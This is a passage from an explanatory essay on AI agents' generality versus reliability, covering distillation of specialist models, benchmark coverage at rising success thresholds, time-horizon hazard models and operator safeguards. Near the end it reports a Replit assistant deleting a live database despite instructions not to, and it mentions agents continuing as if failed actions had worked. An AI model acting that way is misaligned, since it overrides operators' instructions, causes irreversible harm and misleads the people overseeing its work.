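5. It makes the student more likely to write the tokens that the teacher rates as more probable than the student did, and less likely to write the others.

The training signal for each token is

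log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the student gave a token a 40% chance and the teacher gives it 80%, the signal is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 10%, the signal is −1.39. These signals show where in a long attempt the student went wrong, which a single reward at the end can't do. Xiaomi adds a reward for correct results, so the student can also learn things that its teacher hasn't learned.

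The method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, has spread quickly. DeepSeek-V4 uses more than ten teachers and Solar Open 2 uses twelve. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among models built similarly.

### What the combined model loses

Xiaomi published its model's scores before and after this process, along with the best teacher's score on each test. Six of the twelve tests appear here.

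| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

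The student beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve tests, though mostly by less than a point. The exceptions don't fit the report's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance "across all domains". On BrowseComp, the student gained only about a third of the teacher's advantage. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before training, and its score fell by 3.9 points.

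Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Branch and Consolidate* that such losses are likely when the specialist models have moved far from the student. They find that the method then works less well, because specialist and student predict different next words, which makes it harder for the student to learn from the specialist. They tested the method with six specialists that the Chinese company Kuaishou had trained for fields such as business tasks and visual perception. The specialists scored 3.6 points higher than the student on average.

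The basic method recovered only 30% of that gain, and its score on business tasks for agents fell from 72.9 to 69.3. The best earlier variant recovered 80%, and Liang and colleagues' version recovered 97%. Their version starts from an average of all the models' weights, trains the student on tasks that a specialist can do and the student can't, and gives every teacher equal influence. It also uses a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to limit drift.

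The 97% figure slightly overstates how closely the combined model matched the specialists, because it beat the perception specialist by 1.3 points, which offsets shortfalls elsewhere. On the other five abilities taken together, it recovered 90% of the gain. The results for four of the six abilities also come entirely from the company's private tests. Even so, the combined model never trailed a specialist by as much as a point, so in these domains a single model can come very close to six specialists of the same size.

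Averaging the weights without further training recovered 24% of the gain in this test, and the best merging method recovered 42%. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports 67% for merging a different set of specialists, so how well merging works seems to depend a good deal on which specialists are merged.

### A general factor and uneven profiles

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In late 2025 the research institute Epoch AI analysed scores from many models and benchmarks and found one large general factor and a smaller one that separates kinds of ability. A factor here is a number for each model that helps predict many of its scores.

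Scores in different domains can rise together across models even when improving one ability does not improve the others. Suppose three companies use 20, 40 and 80 units of training, divided between programming and customer service, and a model's score in each domain equals the units used on it. The first company uses 11 units on programming and 9 on customer service, the second 19 and 21, and the third 42 and 38. Both scores rise with total training, and a single factor accounts for nearly all the variation. But none of the companies could have raised one score without using more training or lowering the other score.

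The same pattern would appear if the two domains required the same skills, so that training in either one improved both. Correlations between models can't distinguish these cases, because better models usually differ from weaker ones in size, data and training budget together. Experiments like those by Huan's and Liu's teams are much more informative, because they start from one model and change only its training.

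Even with a strong general factor, models can differ widely on individual tests. In OpenAI's own table from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, though Astra led on other tests. The gap was wider in DeepSeek's tests of slightly older models, where Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75.6% of short factual questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 45.3%, but GPT-5.4 was 360 rating points ahead on professional work. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that lead means winning about 89% of direct comparisons.

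We can't tell from these profiles whether a model's strength in one domain caused its weakness in another, because the companies chose different things to train for.

### Telling a trade-off from neglect

Two domains trade off if improving an agent in one makes it worse in the other even when the developer keeps training for both. A decline that happens only because the developer stopped training for the second domain doesn't show a trade-off.

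An invented example shows how to tell neglect from a trade-off. A model scores 60 in both programming and refunds. After programming practice alone, it scores 80 in programming and 50 in refunds. The developer then starts again from the original model, repeats the same programming practice and adds some refund practice. If the model now scores 80 and 60, the earlier drop in refunds came from neglect. If it scores 72 and 60, the refund practice has lowered its programming score, which points to a trade-off. The extra practice costs money either way, so that part of the dilution argument always holds.

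Several results suggest that skills outside the chosen domains decline because the model stops practising them. Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues gave one version of their model a warm-up that included its own earlier attempts, both good and bad, at shopping and household tasks. After later training on Sokoban, that version's shopping score fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the score of a version without the warm-up fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The warm-up mostly repeated what the model already did, so a little rehearsal seems to have protected the skill.

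The warm-up didn't protect domains it left out. Sokoban was one of these, and after shopping training the warmed-up version's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other version's barely changed. A developer who includes only popular domains in the warm-up may therefore make the others more likely to get worse in later training.

Liang and colleagues' figures show another drop in performance that later training reversed. Kuaishou's first round of extra training raised the original Qwen model's score on business tasks for agents from 54.0 to 72.9, but lowered its general reasoning score from 77.1 to 75.3. The final combined model scored 74.3 on the business tasks and 78.9 on general reasoning, both higher than the original. The model could therefore improve at both, although this took more training.

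A more direct way to avoid conflict is to leave the model's weights unchanged. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trains a short string of numbers, called a soft prompt, that the model reads before the user's request. One specialist scored 83.0, compared with 63.7 for the model it was trained from. With a soft prompt, the original model scored 82.3, recovering 96% of the specialist's gain. When a request doesn't need the prompt, the harness can leave it out and the model behaves as before. So at least some gains from specialist training don't require a permanent loss in other domains, though something still has to choose the right prompt for each request.

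Factual knowledge looks more like a true trade-off, because a model's size limits how much it can store. DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights. At their highest effort settings, the smaller model scores 91.6% on programming problems and the larger 93.5%, but on short factual questions they score 34.1% and 57.9%. A small model can apparently learn many skills quite well while knowing far fewer facts. An agent that can search the web avoids some of this limit, but it needs extra steps to do so.

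### Whether one broad model is cheaper

Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favour specialists. They compare AI systems to organisms, for which an advantage in one habitat often comes with a weakness in another, and to companies, which disappear if they fall below the standard their market demands. But Xiaomi, DeepSeek and the makers of Solar Open 2 each trained specialist models and then combined them into a single broad model.

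Combining specialists doesn't reduce the amount of training, because the developer has to train every specialist and then combine them. The combining step can be fairly short: Liang and colleagues' main run used 164 updates with 256 new tasks each, or about 42,000 tasks, plus repeats of failed ones. Most of the savings come after training. Twelve separate models the size of Solar Open 2 would have a total of 3 trillion weights, compared with 250 billion for the combined model. Solar also uses only 15 billion of its weights for each token, so abilities that a request doesn't need take up memory but add relatively little computation.

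A much smaller specialist model can still be cheaper for one job done very often. Suppose a broad model costs 10 cents per task, and a specialist costs 2 cents but takes $50,000 to build. If they are equally reliable, the specialist breaks even after 625,000 tasks. A company with one such job would save $30,000 over a million tasks. If it instead had twenty different jobs of 10,000 tasks each, it would spend $1 million building specialists to save $16,000 in running costs. The broad model also avoids having to send each request to the right specialist, which is awkward when one task involves a spreadsheet, a website and a letter.

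Solar Open 2 shows that the benefit of targeting a domain can be smaller than it first appears. Its developers aimed it at Korean office work, and on their own test of that work it scored 86.8, against 86.9 for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, which is more than six times its size. But the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, which is close to Solar's size, scored only 1.8 points lower than Solar, at 85.0, and did 3.4 points better on fixing software bugs. Solar Open 2 improved greatly on the previous Solar model, which scored 3.4 on the office test, but much of that gain could come from better general agent abilities.

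Specialist training is impractical for rare tasks, even if combining its results becomes easy. No developer will collect thousands of practice tasks for one laboratory's weighing machine. An agent that reads the machine's files has to rely on what transfers from its training in programming. It will probably do much better at this than at tasks in a field that shares little with any domain chosen for training.

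## How breadth shrinks as the required reliability rises

Any agent succeeds more often in some domains than in others, so the number of domains it covers depends on the success rate its user needs. To put a number on practical generality, the user can list the domains that matter and give each one a weight, such as its share of the work, so that the weights add up to 1. Then

G(*r*, *c*) is the total weight of the domains in which the agent succeeds at a rate of at least *r* and a cost of at most *c* per task.

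In an invented example, ten domains have equal weight. A generalist agent succeeds 85% of the time in each. A specialist agent succeeds 97% of the time in three and 60% in the other seven. Both are within the user's budget.

| Required success rate | Domains the generalist covers | Domains the specialist covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 3 |
| 95% | 0 | 3 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

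A user who needs 95% reliability and chooses by average would buy the generalist, which averages 85% against the specialist's 71% but doesn't reach 95% in any of the ten domains. G also depends on how the domains are weighted. If the specialist's three domains make up 90% of the user's work, its G at 95% is 0.9 instead of 0.3.

G can also drop abruptly as *r* rises. The generalist covers everything when *r* is 85% and nothing when it is 86%, so reporting G at several values of *r* is more informative than reporting it at one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises setting the minimum acceptable results before testing, which also stops a seller from choosing the threshold that makes its agent look best.

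Users who can recognise failures can make up for low reliability by spending more on retries. With one retry, the generalist's success rate rises to almost 98%, provided the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. It then covers all ten domains at 95% reliability, with an average of 1.15 attempts per task.

### Five kinds of business work

This table can be made with real results from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 simulated tasks in five domains: shop orders, car insurance, travel bookings, IT support at an online bank, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. Ordinary code checks the final records, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. Each model attempted each task 20 times. For four of the models, the table shows the number of domains in which the model reached a given average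 success rate.

| Required success rate | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the 50% threshold, the two GPT models cover the most domains, but at 80% they cover none. GPT-5.6 Sol covers more domains than Kimi K3 at the two lowest thresholds but fewer at 70% and 80%. The counts could easily shift, since each success rate has a standard error of about three to four percentage points. Claude Opus 5, for example, missed a fifth domain at the 50% threshold by 0.05 percentage points. But the drop in coverage is much too large to be noise, and no model reached 83% in any domain. The counts also don't account for cost.

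### How errors compound

Success rates depend partly on task length. Suppose a task fails as soon as one step fails, and each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before. An agent then completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. At 97% per step, it completes ten steps 74% of the time, and at 85% only 20% of the time. To complete ten steps 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.5% of the time.

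Under the same formula, small improvements are valuable once an agent is already accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to calculate how many steps an agent can complete at a given success rate. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete 69 steps half the time, while one that gets 99.5% right can complete 138. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore make longer tasks feasible.

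The steps in real tasks are rarely independent, because errors tend to cluster in the tasks an agent finds hard. Suppose every task has ten steps, and an agent makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten but gets each step of the tenth wrong 30% of the time. It gets 97% of steps right on average and completes about 90% of tasks, whereas multiplying the average step rate over ten steps would predict only 74%.

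An agent can also complete more tasks if it corrects its own mistakes. If it gets 85% of its steps right but notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes before they do harm, 3% of its steps end in failure. It then completes ten steps 74% of the time instead of 20%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that real models may correct their mistakes and that their accuracy per step is not constant. But some mistakes are hard to notice, such as reading the wrong column of weights, and others are impossible to undo, such as sending a customer's refund to a stranger.

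Poor recovery from setbacks seems to be a large part of the problem in business tasks. Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs on ThinkingBox-Bench by their most obvious symptom. In about 80% of them, averaged over 14 models, the agent had not recovered from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. For Claude Opus 5, the share was 96%. Some agents carried on as if the failed action had worked. These symptoms may not be the underlying causes, since an agent may have caused the tool error by misunderstanding the request several steps earlier.

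### Task length and the constant-hazard model

Counting steps is difficult when agents take different routes through a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation updates with new models, instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the agent's success on tasks of many lengths. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

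Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time, however far it has got. This chance is the hazard. If T is the 50% horizon, then

chance of completing a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/T).

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

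Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*, to METR's data:

chance of completing a task of length *t* = 0.5^((*t*/T)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When *k* is below 1, the hazard appears to fall as the task goes on. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. The table shows what this implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

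| | Constant hazard | *k* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of completing a four-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6 seconds |

The second model predicts higher success rates on long tasks but much shorter horizons at high reliability. Neither 99% figure is very trustworthy. The curve METR uses fits slightly better than the one with *k*, and Ord says it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. So nobody knows how long a task an agent can handle at the reliability that much useful work requires.

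Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, also falls short of the constant-hazard prediction. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of more than five hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand source, reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which is at most 0.19 of the 50% horizon. However, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the curve, but it illustrates how much shorter the horizon can be than the headline figure when a user needs higher reliability.

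Time horizons don't measure breadth, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The time a task takes a human may also not mean the same thing in different domains. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that it can diverge considerably from the number of steps an agent needs. To calculate G from horizons, a user would need a separate horizon for each domain.

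### Whether agents fail less as a task goes on

A falling curve of this kind can appear even if an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works. In an invented example, the hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour for half the tasks in a test and ten hours for the other half. The agent completes 41% of four-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. Under a single constant hazard, 41% at four hours would imply 17% at eight. The hazard seems to fall only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes come from the easier half.

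Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. Curves like METR's are compatible with a hazard that rises during each task, whatever their apparent trend. Repeated runs provide more information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task has to be more than twice as long for the two to be equally likely, and if it rises, less than twice as long.

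When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the results pointed to a hazard that rises, at least on average. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. The test assumes that a longer task is like a shorter one that continues, but METR never observes the same task at two lengths.

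How a user should deal with failures depends on their cause. If they build up within a task, checks along the way should help most. If some tasks are much harder for the agent than others, the user may gain more by finding out which ones and giving them to someone else. Zhao's criticism doesn't make the 99% horizon any more certain, though, because the estimates of overall success at each task length are just as uncertain however the failures arise.

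### Success on every run

Repeated runs suggest that a 50% success rate largely reflects differences between tasks, rather than an even chance of success on each one. METR examined GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around GPT-5's 50% horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

On ThinkingBox-Bench, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 attempts. With the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them every time, so its successes were concentrated in tasks it could do reliably. Kimi K3 scored only nine points lower on single attempts but completed just 17.6% of tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

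The ranking of models can also change. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks, five times each. The tasks came from engineers in Toptal's expert network, and most of the scoring used executable checks. The table compares the two leading models.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, with partial credit | 67.3% | 63.7% |
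| Runs with full marks | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full marks at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full marks all five times | 9 | 15 |
| Median steps per run | 160 | 33 |

Opus 5.5 would be more useful to someone who can test several attempts and keep the best, while Astra would suit someone who needs each attempt to work. The difference in average score could be due to chance. Vrdoljak and colleagues don't test the difference between 9 and 15, but Astra's scores also varied about half as much as Opus 5.5's between runs of the same task. The researchers chose these tasks for their difficulty, so both models would probably do better on everyday programming.

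*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar drop. Of 24 tasks with at least one pass, only 12 passed on every run. The variation was concentrated in a minority of tasks, and the median task's score barely changed between runs. A few repeated runs before deployment can reveal many of the unstable tasks, but they will often miss rare failures, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row.

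### Whether reliability has kept pace with average success

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. The average success rate rose substantially over the period, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly. That score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

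The components of reliability improved unevenly. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their actual success rates better. But their results still varied between identical runs, and rewording a request still made many of them fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can approach a task in more ways, so its runs differ more.

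Newer agents may still be much more useful to someone who needs reliability, because consistent failure also raises the consistency score. Suppose an old agent succeeds 10% of the time on every task and a new one succeeds 80% of the time. The old agent scores 0.64 for consistency and the new one 0.36, yet the new agent succeeds three times in a row on 51% of tasks and the old one on 0.1%. The robustness measures likewise compare each agent with its own normal performance. These measures help show what developers have neglected, but G at a fixed threshold can rise quickly while the combined score stays flat.

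In METR's early data, as Ord reports, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. So raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the tasks agents could do, but the length of those tasks grew about as fast. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but has not measured one. If the constant-hazard model held and horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

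Agents have become more reliable in that they can complete longer tasks at a fixed success rate, at least in software and at success rates up to 80%. Their consistency from one run to the next has lagged. There is little evidence on whether reliability has improved for users who need a 99% success rate.

### How operators get reliability from unreliable agents

People who run agents mostly work around these limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, including 86 with deployed agents, and interviewed 20 teams. It found that practitioners achieve reliability through the design of the whole system rather than better algorithms. The survey is better evidence of how teams build working systems than of how often agents work, because teams that gave up on their agents had no deployed system to describe.

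Amazon's warehouse agent, described earlier, is an example of this trade-off. Its fixed procedure, tested tools and human review of repairs make it more reliable on dock alarms, but it gives up nearly every other task the backbone model could attempt. The loss doesn't matter to Amazon, because all other domains have a weight of zero for this agent.

Operators can also have a person approve the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues credit this with the wide adoption of programming assistants, because a programmer can catch mistakes before they take effect. An agent that acts alone lacks this protection. The researchers cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and they recommend requiring more reliability as an agent's autonomy increases. An agent that is general enough for a programmer who reviews every suggestion can therefore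 be useless to a company that wants to leave it running overnight.

### Breadth with checking and escalation

Narrowing an agent's job leaves tasks that someone or something else still has to do. In the ten-domain example, suppose 100 tasks arrive, ten from each domain. Before any of the generalist's results take effect, a check flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, and sends all the flagged results to a person.

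| Arrangement | Results the agent delivers | Wrong results among them | Tasks left for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist on every task, no check | 100 | 29 | 0 |
| Specialist in its three domains only | 30 | 1 | 70 |
| Generalist on every task, no check | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Generalist on every task, with check | 82 | 1.5 | 18 |

With the check, under 2% of the generalist's delivered results are wrong, compared with 3% for the specialist in its three domains. The generalist also leaves far less work for people. If an agent's attempt costs 50 cents and a person's work costs $8 a task, the 100 tasks cost $192 with the generalist and $575 with the specialist, not counting the check. The same check would lower the specialist's error rate in its domains to 0.3%, so the specialist remains the better choice for a user who needs 99% of results there to be correct.

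The advantage depends heavily on how many wrong results the check catches. If it catches only half, 8.5% of what the generalist delivers is wrong, and it has to catch about 83% to match the specialist's 3%. Software tests may manage this, but an agent's own judgement is less promising, especially across many domains. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence had generally become better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench. On GAIA, where the tasks are more varied, it had not noticeably improved, and for some of the newest models it had got worse.

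Operators also cannot rely on noticing failures. Many failed runs on ThinkingBox-Bench ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so a check that looks only for error messages would miss them.

Agents also have trouble deciding when to change course. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives them analytical tasks in which the right decision may be to continue, divert or stop. In one of these three groups of tasks, the best agent made every decision correctly in all three attempts on 11% of tasks, and 11 of the 13 agents did so on none. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on the tasks that called for stopping, where it succeeded in all three attempts at every task it solved at least once. A broad agent can therefore serve a user better than a narrow one if something outside the model checks its work, but it is risky to rely on the agent to know when to ask for help.
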